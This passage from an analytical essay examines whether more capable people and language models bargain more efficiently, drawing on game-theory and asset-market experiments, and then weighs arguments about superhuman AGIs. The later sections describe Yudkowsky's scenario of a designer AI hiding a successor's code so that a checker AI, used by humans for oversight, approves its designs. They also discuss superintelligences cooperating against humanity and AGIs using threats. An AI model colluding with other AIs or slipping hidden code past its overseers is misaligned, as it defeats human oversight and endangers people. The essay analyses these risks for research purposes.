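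By contrast, when Lambrecht and colleagues disclosed test scores in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell because high scorers trusted weak partners less. Both results make sense if people cooperate only as long as they expect their partner to continue. A partner who plays chess seems likely to stop early because they have worked out the ending, and a low-scoring partner seems likely to lapse.

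Disclosure didn't always make the stronger player more demanding. In the battle of the sexes, high scorers insisted on their preferred outcome when the two payoffs were fairly close but conceded when they were further apart. Lambrecht and colleagues point out that standard game theory, which assumes that everyone is known to be rational, gives no useful prediction about any of this.

Letting people discuss the centipede game doesn't seem to be enough to produce the equilibrium, in which the first player stops at the first move. Bornstein, Kugler and Ziegelmeyer ran the game with both groups and individuals in 2004, and Levitt and colleagues list that study among the experiments in which few players stopped at the first move. Groups might be expected to stop sooner than individuals, since Wildschut and colleagues found that groups treat each other more competitively.

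### Defecting in a game played once

Beliefs about the partner matter much less in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because defecting earns more whatever the partner does. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* (2013) reports that more intelligent people were more likely to defect in a laboratory experiment. If everyone behaved like the more intelligent participants, pairs would lose more of what they could have earned by cooperating.

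The explanation offered there is that human brains evolved among people who met repeatedly and could recognize each other, so an anonymous game played once is unfamiliar, and intelligent people understand it better. A simpler possibility is that they read the payoff table more accurately. The higher-scoring truck drivers in the study by Burks and colleagues were more trusting, but the strangers they trusted could reciprocate. Ability seems to reduce cooperation mainly in games where nobody can reciprocate.

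### Language models in the centipede game and the traveler's dilemma

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models two versions of the centipede game, with reasoning turned off. The pool starts at 40 units and grows by 40 with each pass, and a player who stops takes three quarters of it. If both players pass all six times, they get nothing in one version and split the pool evenly in the other. The researchers asked each model what it would do at every move instead of having the models play full games against each other.

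GPT-5.4-Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B stopped almost every time at most moves. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with an even split at the end. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, stopped every time from move 3 onwards. Two copies of GPT-5.4 would therefore end the game with at most 120 units in the pool, while two copies of GPT-5.1 would reach the final split with at least twice as much. Saponara and colleagues suggest that the newer model may stop earlier because OpenAI trained it to be less eager to please.

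Stopping early isn't a reliable sign of good reasoning in these models. GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B scored below 23% overall on a test of whether they understood the rules, while most of the models scored above 97%. The payoffs also grow more slowly than in Levitt's game, so passing is riskier. Passing at move 1 is worthwhile if the other player is more than 14% likely to pass, but that threshold rises to 33% at move 2 and 45% at move 3. GPT-5.4's choice to stop at move 3 could therefore be a reasonable bet against an unknown partner. Telling the models to care more about the other player's payoff generally made them less likely to stop.

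Benchmarks may count this kind of stopping as a strength. Affonso's measure of strategic depth includes how closely a model follows backward induction in centipede games. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, estimated how many steps ahead 22 models reasoned in 13 games played once. The reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did best in most games, although smaller models sometimes matched or beat them. Reasoning more steps ahead should help a player in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, but two copies of a model playing the centipede game could earn less with each extra step.

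The results differ in the traveler's dilemma. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of open-weight models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Copies of each model played 200 rounds and could see the previous 40. The table gives the average claim, scaled from 0 (the lowest allowed) to 100 (the highest).

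| Stage of training | Smallest bonus | Bonus twice as large | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 39.6 | 39.8 | 40.7 | 37.9 |
| After training on example answers | 67.2 | 66.9 | 67.0 | 67.4 |
| After further training on preferences or rewards | 62.6 | 62.1 | 61.4 | 60.4 |

Post-training raised claims, and so probably the pair's earnings, but it lowered average cooperation in the six other games that Liu and colleagues tested. The models hardly reacted when the bonus grew eightfold, whereas the Virginia students' average claim fell from 83 to 33 on the same scale when their bonus grew sixteenfold. Like people, the models claimed more than the equilibrium predicts, but they don't seem to have chosen their claims by weighing the temptation to undercut.

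## Traders' cognitive ability and the efficiency of experimental markets

Players in the centipede game and the traveler's dilemma must guess what a single partner will do. Traders on an exchange deal with many people at once, under rules that determine who trades and at what price. These rules can partly replace the reasoning that a private bargain requires.

Economists call a market efficient in two different senses. Allocative efficiency means that goods end up with the people who value them most, which is the same as capturing the whole surplus in a negotiation. Price efficiency means that an asset's price matches what it is worth. A market can have one without the other. If a share pays every owner the same dividends, it hardly matters who holds it, but traders could still pay five times its value.

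### Random traders who capture almost all the surplus

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that bid at random. The programs traded in a double auction, where buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. The only restriction was that no program could trade at a loss, so a buyer never bid more than the item was worth to it and a seller never asked for less than its cost. This restriction was enough for the programs to capture close to 100% of the surplus. Gode and Sunder concluded that this kind of efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction and not from the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

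In the earlier midpoint game, a seller who valued an object at 0.40 and a buyer who valued it at 0.60 failed to trade. Suppose instead that they name prices at random, with the buyer bidding between 0 and 0.60 and the seller asking between 0.40 and 1. The bid is at least as high as the ask in only one try out of 18 on average, but they have a 99.7% chance of trading within 100 tries. Random traders never hold out for a better price, and the auction gives them many chances to trade, while the traders in the midpoint game had only one.

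The auction also tends to send goods to the buyers who value them most. If one buyer values an item at 0.90 and another at 0.80, and both bid at random up to those values, the second outbids the first 44% of the time, but this loses only 0.10 of value. Selling to a buyer who values the item at 0.30 would lose 0.60, but that buyer outbids the first only one time in six, and no seller whose cost is above 0.30 will accept the bid.

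In simulations, random bidding captures nearly all the gains from trade, which would leave more intelligent traders almost nothing to add. But *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the simulations and finds that this result depends crucially on a previously unnoticed assumption about the trading rules.

The ban on losses that Gode and Sunder imposed on their trading programs isn't really a market rule. An exchange can stop people from spending money they don't have, but it can't stop them from overpaying, because it has no way to observe what an item is worth to each buyer. Traders have to avoid losses themselves, and some fail, as GPT-4o-mini's loss-making supply contracts showed. A very small amount of intelligence therefore seems necessary, and Gode and Sunder's programs had it built in.

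### Bubbles in an asset with a known value

In Gode and Sunder's market, an item is worth a fixed amount to each trader. The buyer of a share can resell it, so how much it is worth to them depends on what others will pay later.

In *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988) had people trade a share for 15 periods. The share paid a random dividend after each period, and everyone knew the possible amounts and their probabilities. Dividends were the only source of value, so if the expected dividend is 24 cents, a share is worth 15 × $0.24 = $3.60 at the start, $3.36 after the first payment, and 24 cents just before the last.

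Traders need only multiplication to calculate the asset's value, yet 14 of the 22 experiments produced price bubbles, in which the price rises well above that value and typically crashes later. Prices tended to rise after periods with many more bids than offers. *A Review of Research into Smith, Suchanek and Williams Markets*, which covers 33 published articles and 25 working papers, calls the Smith, Suchanek and Williams design the most commonly used for experimental asset markets.

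Backward induction should prevent a bubble. Nobody should pay more than 24 cents in the last period, so nobody should pay more than 48 cents in the period before, and so on back to $3.60 in the first period. The same reasoning ends the centipede game at the first move, but here it leads to the right price.

Traders who follow that argument can still overpay on purpose. In period 6, a share is worth $2.40. A trader who expects to resell it for $4.50 in period 7 should be willing to pay $4.00, since she expects a profit of 74 cents including the dividend. A bubble can therefore form even when all traders know the true value, if enough of them doubt that the others do.

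Bubbles can also form among traders with almost no reasoning ability. Duffy and Unver gave Gode and Sunder's random traders a little more structure to suit this market, and these "near-zero-intelligence" traders generated bubbles and crashes comparable to those in the laboratory. A double auction therefore doesn't guarantee accurate prices, though it nearly guarantees a good allocation.

One standard measure of mispricing is relative deviation. If *P* is the price in a period, *V* the value in that period, *N* the number of periods and *V̄* the average value over all periods, it is

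relative deviation = (1/*N*) × Σ(*P* − *V*) / *V̄*

Suppose the price stays at $3 for all 15 periods. The average value is $1.92, so the average overpricing is $1.08 and the relative deviation is 56%. Underpricing in some periods offsets part of the overpricing in others. A variant that ignores the sign of each gap gives 64%.

### Sorting traders by ability

In *Cognitive bubbles*, Bosch-Rosa, Meissner and Bosch-Domènech (2017) used much the same approach as Proto and colleagues at Warwick. They used a battery of tests to sort people into high and low cognitive sophistication, then invited the two groups to separate asset markets. The usual bubbles and crashes appeared in the low group's markets but not in the high group's. This is the clearest evidence that more able people make a market's prices more accurate, although sorting people by score leaves the same doubt about the cause as in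 the Warwick study.

In a 2015 version of the paper, Bosch-Rosa and colleagues saw the result as strong support for the view that confused participants cause these bubbles. If so, we may learn little from laboratory bubbles about real markets, where most money belongs to people who understand what they are buying.

Confusion probably isn't the only cause. In *It is not just confusion!*, Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa compared people's initial price forecasts in two markets, one with six human traders and one with a single human and five computer traders. People trading only with computers don't have to guess what other people will do, so their errors suggest confusion. The researchers found that confusion and uncertainty about other traders contributed equally to the median error in the first forecast. They also gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious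 answers are wrong. Uncertainty about other traders affected people with perfect scores more, and had no significant effect on people with low scores.

Able traders may therefore misprice an asset because they are thinking about the others. If so, mixed groups should misprice it more. In *Diversity in Cognitive Ability Enlarges Mispricing in Experimental Asset Markets*, Hanaki, Akiyama and colleagues (2017) divided people at the median test score and formed markets of six high scorers, six low scorers, or three of each. All participants knew their own type, and in some sessions they also knew the others'. Mispricing was significantly greater in the mixed markets than in the uniform ones.

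Mixing high and low scorers had the opposite effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where high scorers gave the others a reason to cooperate. In an asset market, a high scorer who expects low scorers to overpay has a reason to buy early and sell to them.

Smith and colleagues found that bubbles also became less common as traders gained experience, but experience may not be enough to prevent them. Kopányi-Peuker and Weber (2018) titled their study *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles*.

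### Language models in a market with a constant value

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran markets based on this design, each with 20 copies of the same model as traders, but kept the value of a share constant. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each period, a share pays 0.4 or 1.0, averaging 0.7, and cash earns 5% interest. Since 14 units of cash also earn 0.7, a share is worth 14, and after 30 periods the experimenters buy back every share at that price. Henning and colleagues also ran 19 markets with human traders.

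Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran the same market for 20 periods with 14 models. Both teams report the average squared gap between price and value. The table also gives the square root of that average, which is easier to compare with the value of 14.

| Traders | Study | Average squared gap | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Ouyang and Sui | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ouyang and Sui | 0.05 | 0.2 |
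| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Ouyang and Sui | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Henning and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | Henning and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Henning and colleagues | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | Henning and colleagues | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | Henning and colleagues | 17.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Henning and colleagues | 26.4 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ouyang and Sui | 49.7 | 7.0 |
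| GPT-4o Mini | Ouyang and Sui | 106.0 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Ouyang and Sui | 113.8 | 10.7 |
| People | Henning and colleagues | 429.8 | 20.7 |

Every model in the table priced the share more accurately than people did. Newer versions also tended to do better than older ones, and the improvement was most striking between Llama 3.1 and 3.3, which have the same number of parameters. But the test is easy, because the prompt states that each share converts to 14 units at the end, so a model can trade at the right price by repeating that number. People had similar instructions and produced bubbles anyway, which makes the models' accuracy more impressive, but the result doesn't show how they would price an asset whose value they had to work out.

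Ouyang and Sui found that their models, like human traders, sold shares that had risen since purchase more readily than shares that had fallen, and projected recent price rises into the future. These projections were stronger the further ahead the models looked. After a 10% price rise, their forecast of the return over the next ten periods was about 6 percentage points higher. Prompts that discouraged these habits made bubbles significantly smaller, and prompts that encouraged them made bubbles larger.

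### Better reasoning can make a bubble

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where nobody trades directly. Six agents forecast the price for 50 periods, and the average forecast sets it:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The average dividend is 3 and the interest rate is 5%, so the asset is worth 3/0.05 = 60. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. An agent earns 1,300 points for a perfect forecast and nothing for one that is off by more than 7.

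Agents in this market lose little when they all make the same mistake, and knowing the true value doesn't help an agent when the others are too optimistic. If all six agents keep forecasting 80, the price is about 79 and each earns 1,276 points. If one of them sticks to the true value of 60, the price drops to about 76, and that agent earns nothing while the other five still earn about 850 each.

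The table gives the average relative deviation when six copies of one model set the price, and how often a bubble formed. Saxena and colleagues define a bubble as a price above 300 for at least three periods.

| Agents | Relative deviation | Runs with a bubble |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 617% | 100% |
| OLMO3-7B-Think | 608% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 325% | 100% |
| People | 240% | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 212% | 40% |
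| o3 | 142% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 26% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that models of middling capability cause the bubbles, because weaker models don't extrapolate well enough to drive the price up and the strongest calculate that the asset is worth 60. The most direct evidence is that the bubbles disappeared when they switched off Qwen3-14B's reasoning and changed nothing else, so for this model, reasoning made the market less accurate.

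o3 fits the pattern poorly. It is stronger than Gemini 2.5 Flash on most benchmarks, but its agents formed a bubble every time. Some of the accurate models may also have had help from memory, since the human version of this experiment dates from 2008. When Saxena and colleagues asked them directly, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash could identify the experiment and its main result, whereas Qwen3-14B could not. None of the models knew how high the human bubbles had gone, and none copied them.

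Including accurate models in a mixed market doesn't reliably keep prices accurate. Saxena and colleagues ran 50 markets with one agent from each of six models, only two of which form bubbles when they trade with copies of themselves. Bubbles formed in about half the runs, sometimes after a long calm. Henning and colleagues ran markets with four agents from each of six models. Prices stayed near the true value in two of three runs and formed a bubble in the third. Ouyang and Sui found that pairing an accurate model with a bubble-prone one often reduced mispricing but sometimes left it as bad as before. In *Can Large Language Models Trade*, Lopez Lira gave agents roles such as value investor or momentum trader and found that the mix of roles determined whether prices formed bubbles or reacted too little.

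### A trader's profit and the market's accuracy

The traders who do best aren't necessarily the ones who make prices accurate. In Henning and colleagues' mixed markets, Mistral Large finished with the most, at 690 units, and Grok-2 with the least, at 669. GPT-4o had priced the share almost perfectly when trading with copies of itself, but it finished with 671, slightly less than the 674 of GPT-3.5, the least accurate of the six models.

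A trader who never bought or sold would have finished with about 674 units on average, made up of 432 from the cash, 186 from dividends and the interest on them, and 56 from selling back four shares. Trading can't raise the average above that, because a share pays the same to whoever holds it and every purchase only moves cash from one trader to another. The huge bubbles in the human markets therefore moved money from people who bought late to people who sold in time, without reducing the total surplus.

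Outside the laboratory, prices guide investment, so wrong prices can waste value. If investors value a firm at five times what it is worth, it can easily raise money for a factory that will never earn back its cost. None of these experiments includes investment decisions, so they measure how wrong prices are but not how much value the errors would waste.

Saxena and colleagues show the conflict between profit and stability most clearly. They put one agent from a stronger model in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents, which always form bubbles. Both GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash began by forecasting 60, then started following the trend when this earned them nothing. GPT-5 Mini followed it cautiously, which slowed the bubble, but it earned only 320 points per period, while the Qwen agents averaged 406.

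Gemini modelled how the others were forecasting and tried to stay a step ahead. It earned 536 points, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and the bubbles rose and burst faster than in a market of six Qwen agents. Some of its advantage may have come from memory, since its explanations sometimes cited the price formula, which nobody had given it. A fund choosing between the two models by earnings would pick Gemini, even though it made prices less stable.

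Each forecaster in this market is paid for accuracy, so unlike traders who buy and sell shares, they can all lose at once. The six agents averaged about 413 points with Gemini among them and 392 with GPT-5 Mini, so Gemini gained more than the Qwen agents lost. But both groups earned less than a third of the 1,300 points possible if all six had kept forecasting 60.

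## What the evidence implies about superhuman agents

Some writers on AI expect much more capable agents to avoid losses like those in the forecasting market almost entirely. No experiment covers agents that far exceed people at everything relevant to bargaining, so an argument from the experiments has to run like this:

1. Among the people and models that researchers have tested, more able agents reach more efficient agreements.
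2. The relationship continues beyond the tested range of ability.
3. Agents far more able than people would therefore bargain with almost no loss.

The conclusion could be true even if one of the premises is false, because the writers who defend it argue mainly from theory.

### Whether ability raises efficiency among tested agents

The human studies could understate or overstate the effect of intelligence. Their narrow range of participants may hide part of a real effect, while schooling or familiarity with abstract games may explain part of the high scorers' advantage.

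Stronger language models have usually also been trained differently, so the cleanest comparisons change only how long one model reasons. Their results are mixed. Longer reasoning helped GPT-5.2 settle supply contracts sooner and helped Gemini conserve an energy reserve, but it didn't help Grok with the same reserve, and it caused price bubbles among Qwen3-14B agents. Greater size didn't help Tabacof and Joglekar's Gemma models learn to logroll.

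So the first premise holds only for some kinds of bargain. It holds best where the waste comes from mistakes, as in the supply contract.

### Extending the trend

In the supply contract, delay cancelled the advantage that the strongest tier of models had over the weakest. Without counting delay, the weakest tier lost 9.0% of the possible surplus, the middle tier 3.6% and the strongest 1.1%. Each step up removed between 60% and 70% of the remaining loss. At that rate, and still without counting delay, the next tier would lose about 0.4%, and a pair of superhuman agents would lose almost nothing.

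Other trends give absurd answers when extended. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues estimated that pairs of students one standard deviation above average cooperated in about 32% of rounds, 10 percentage points more than the whole sample. If that trend were linear, pairs about eight standard deviations above average would cooperate in every round, though the uncertainty in the estimate allows anywhere from four to 78. Cooperation may not even keep rising, because the game had a known last round, and backward induction would rule out cooperation between two perfectly rational, selfish players.

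In some bargains, ability alone also cannot produce a fully efficient outcome. In the private-value trade that Myerson and Satterthwaite analysed, even the most skilled traders could not achieve more than 84% of the possible gains on average unless they could prove what the object was worth to them.

Developers have also already replaced most of the models in these experiments. Newer models might do better, but in Affonso's games, OpenAI's newer small models were not more cooperative than its older ones.

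### The case for near-perfect bargains

People who expect superhuman agents to bargain almost without loss mostly do so because they think such agents could use methods that people can't, not because of these trends.

In *AGI Ruin*, last updated in May 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that advanced AI systems could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. He writes that "Any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent". For example, people might use one AI to check another's designs for tiny machines. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker wants paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a reason to approve them.

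Yudkowsky adds a version that needs no unusual decision theory. The designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design, and a superhuman checker can see that this new system will divide the universe between the designer and the checker. The new system then carries out the agreement.

Scott Alexander describes a similar merger in Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), which he published on April Fools' Day and presented as speculation. An AI that wants paperclips meets one that wants thumbtacks. If they fight, each risks destruction, both spend resources on weapons, the winner may be too weak to resist a third party, and the loser may destroy everything as it is defeated. They may also both be able to predict who would win, which makes fighting pointless. If the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of victory, both could rewrite themselves into one successor that wants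 paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix, which Alexander calls a values handshake.

The handshake would also capture gains that a simple division would miss. Suppose 50 of 100 stars can each yield two units of paperclips or one of thumbtacks, and the other 50 can each yield one unit of paperclips or two of thumbtacks. Two AIs that each take a random half of the stars make about 75 units apiece. A merged AI gets the gains of logrolling without haggling, because it can use each star for the product that star yields more of, and it makes 100 units of each.

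If the two AIs wanted their successor to make both paperclips and thumbtacks, they would have to agree on the mix itself as its goal. A successor that maximized 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks would make only paperclips on any star equally suited to making both.

### How far the experiments bear on these methods

Most of the experiments test whether ability reduces waste among agents who can't read each other's plans or rebuild themselves.

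| Evidence | Waste that ability might reduce | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with several issues | Trades missed by misjudging priorities | Whether agents could prove their priorities |
| Repeated dilemmas and shared resources | Lapses, distrust and poor planning | Whether agents would cooperate more if they could inspect each other |
| Centipede game and traveler's dilemma | Little, since foresight can add to the waste | Whether agents who foresaw the ending would bind themselves first |
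| Asset markets | Prices far from true value | How much real investment those prices would misdirect |
| Comparisons of countries | Corruption and insecure property, if ability is the cause | How much surplus any particular bargain lost |

*CoopEval*, the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues, comes closest to the methods Yudkowsky and Alexander have in mind, since contracts the models proposed greatly raised their earnings. But the experimenters enforced every contract. The optimistic case depends on agents creating that enforcement themselves, and the experiment doesn't test whether more capable agents could.

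### Why rational parties might still fight

Fearon illustrates the puzzle of war with two sides who have to divide $100. Either can choose to fight, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split that gives each more than that. But if each is sure of winning, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy both. With these costs, no deal is possible if each side puts its own chance of winning above 70%.

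Greater ability should help agents agree on their chances of winning a war. Fearon points out that two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. If they still disagree because war is too complicated to analyse, he attributes this to limits on their reasoning. He suspects that such limits may cause more disagreements about military strength than secrets do. If secrets were the main cause, leaders should lower their estimated chance of winning when an adversary refuses to back down, and he knew of no clear case in which they had.

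Better reasoning does less to prevent conflict when one side has private information. Suppose A can demand part of the $100, and B can accept or fight, again with even odds. Fighting costs A $20. It costs B either $5 or $40, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A can safely demand $55, because the remaining $45 is as much as B could expect from a war even if fighting costs it only $5. If A demands $90 instead, B will accept only if fighting costs it $40. A then gets $90 half the time and $30, the value of war, the other half, for an average of $60. A therefore does best to demand $90, which leads to war half the time, even though A knows the odds exactly and has made no mistake.

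B can't prevent this by announcing that war would cost it only $5, because the weaker B would make the same announcement. Fearon notes that a costly signal, such as mobilizing troops, is more believable but can raise the risk of war.

But if B could prove its cost, there would be no war. The tougher B would prove it, and A would demand $55. If B offered no proof, A would infer that it was the weaker B and demand $90, which B would accept. The optimists' case depends heavily on whether advanced agents could offer this kind of proof.

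### What proof and promises might not fix

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, ask when research could reduce conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs). The answer depends partly on whether capable AGIs would avoid costly conflict anyway, which Clifton discusses in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* In the optimistic case Clifton considers, AGIs might let others inspect copies of them, or build a successor that carries out a treaty. If full disclosure would expose a weakness, copies of both sides could examine each other and report only what the bargain requires. Clifton cites a result that agents who can make disclosure conditional on the other side's commitments always have an efficient equilibrium available.

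AGIs may not be able to make themselves transparent to one another in time to avoid conflict. An AGI that spends months designing a more transparent successor could fall behind a rival that doesn't. AGIs might also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another or redesign themselves. And some facts may take too many resources to verify, however capable the agents are, for instance if the only way to learn how hard a civilization would fight is to simulate it in many different situations.

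Rapid growth in ability could also cause conflict by shifting power. Fearon shows how this can happen even when neither side has secrets. Suppose B would win a war against A with 70% probability this year but only 30% from next year on. They are fighting over something worth $100 a year, and both count next year's money at 90% of this year's, so permanent control is worth $1,000. War costs each side $100. Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 1,000 − 100 = $600 to B. If B waits, it can get at most $280, which is the full $100 this year plus later concessions from A worth $180 today. So B attacks, although a permanent 70–30 split would have given B $700 and A $300, compared with $600 and $200 from war.

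A binding promise from A would solve this, but once A was stronger, nothing would hold it to the promise. AGIs that improved at different speeds would face the same problem unless they could already make binding commitments. If they could, they would also avoid fights over things that can't be divided. Powell (2006) argues that such fights are commitment problems. In Clifton's example, two countries could draw lots for a holy site, but without a binding commitment the loser has no reason to honour the result.

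### Threats and early commitments

Strong commitments can also cause losses. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other has to swerve, but if both do it they crash. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that AGIs could face the same temptation. Each gains by committing before it has learned what the others will do, so it may commit before it has thought enough. He compares this to the centipede game, since everyone would do better if they all waited but each does better by moving early.

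Two AGIs might adopt a policy of severely punishing anyone who makes an unfair demand, then find that they disagree about what is fair. The essay mentions two standard definitions of fairness, which give different answers when, for example, two firms divide 100 tons of steel and firm A can use at most 50 tons while firm B can use all 100. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each firm 50 tons. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got, which is 33 tons for A and 67 for B. If each firm commits to the rule that favours it, their demands add up to 117 tons. Neither firm has miscalculated, and more intelligence wouldn't show either that its rule was wrong.

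*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a reply from April 2025, argues that superintelligent agents would not have to hurry to commit. An agent can wait until it reads the others' commitments by simulating them, or until its own thinking is too elaborate for the others to simulate. Both deadlines leave a lot of time to think. This is a good answer to the worry about haste, but two agents could think for a very long time and still hold different ideas of fairness.

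Clifton mentions Yudkowsky's proposal for agents in that position, which is to refuse unfair demands just often enough that the other side gains nothing by making them. If A thinks 50 tons is fair for B and B demands 67, A accepts a little less than 75% of the time, so B expects slightly less than 50 tons. If both sides keep to their own rules, just over a quarter of the steel is wasted on average. This is far better than a war but still far from efficient.

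Better commitment could also make threats more common. Suppose that in 100 dealings, agents whose threats are not fully believed make five threats, and two end in a fight. If their threats become credible, victims might give in nine times out of ten. But if this success leads the agents to make 40 threats, four will end in a fight. Clifton warns that partial improvements in credibility could increase losses in this way, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would remove them.

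Greater skill at misleading others would help an agent hide its true limits, but Kokotajlo argues that bluffing becomes impossible when others can observe the agent's thoughts. Such transparency would remove false threats and strengthen real ones. A capable AGI may also be harder to retaliate against, which gives it less reason to avoid making threats. Kokotajlo calls the essay's claims "weakly held" and doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome.

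One proposed safeguard is to give an AI a surrogate goal, so that it treats a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as a threat against what its owners value. A threatener could then make the harmless threat instead, and little would be lost if it were carried out. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on a related idea, safe Pareto improvements, which are fallbacks for agents whose commitments clash. The best-known version requires strong commitment and disclosure, so it may not help the early, opaque AGIs that Clifton worries about.

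### When one side is much more able

Weaker models sometimes sold to o3 at a loss, but copies of o3 never did. Two superhuman agents bargaining with each other might therefore avoid a kind of waste that arises when one side is more capable than the other, as when a superhuman agent bargains with a person.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that 20 superintelligences would naturally cooperate with each other and not with humanity, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. Such a deal could be efficient for the 20 and disastrous for everyone else, as the builder's bribe was for taxpayers.

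In the discussion of *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, a commenter objects that colonial powers fought each other instead of uniting against the peoples they colonized, and that some local groups took sides. Being much stronger than a third party isn't enough to make rivals cooperate. But the colonial powers couldn't read each other's plans, so their history is weaker evidence about agents that could.

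Verification may depend on the agents' relative ability. A superintelligence could probably check the code of a much simpler program, but an agent of equal ability might hide its intentions as well as the superintelligence can detect them. If greater ability improves both skills at the same rate, two superhuman agents may trust each other no more than two people do. Yudkowsky and Alexander assume that such agents would be better at detecting intentions than at hiding them, and none of the experiments tests that assumption.

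### Ability and goals

Near-perfect bargaining also requires goals that make agreement attractive. Clifton describes agents that value harm to others, and agents that would rather punish forever than accept any settlement except the one they want. If such an agent loses nothing by its own standards from conflict, there may be no agreement that both sides prefer to conflict, however well they bargain.

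Milder spite makes a deal harder but still possible. In Fearon's $100 example, both sides accept any split that gives each at least $30, so A's share can be anywhere from $30 to $70. If each side also values a dollar lost by the other at 50 cents, each needs at least $43.33 to accept peace, and the range shrinks from $40 to about $13. If each values the other's loss as much as its own gain, only an even split is acceptable to both. A small disagreement about the odds or about fairness would then be enough to cause a fight.

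The experiments reveal little about what goals superhuman agents would have, because researchers usually set the goals in the prompt. They do show that goals can matter as much as ability. In Huynh and colleagues' game, a selfish instruction greatly changed how Claude played without changing its ability.

Training could produce spite without anyone intending it. If developers select the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can win by giving up a few points to make its opponent lose more. Clifton suggests finding and removing training environments that reward this, provided that the resulting agents remain competitive.
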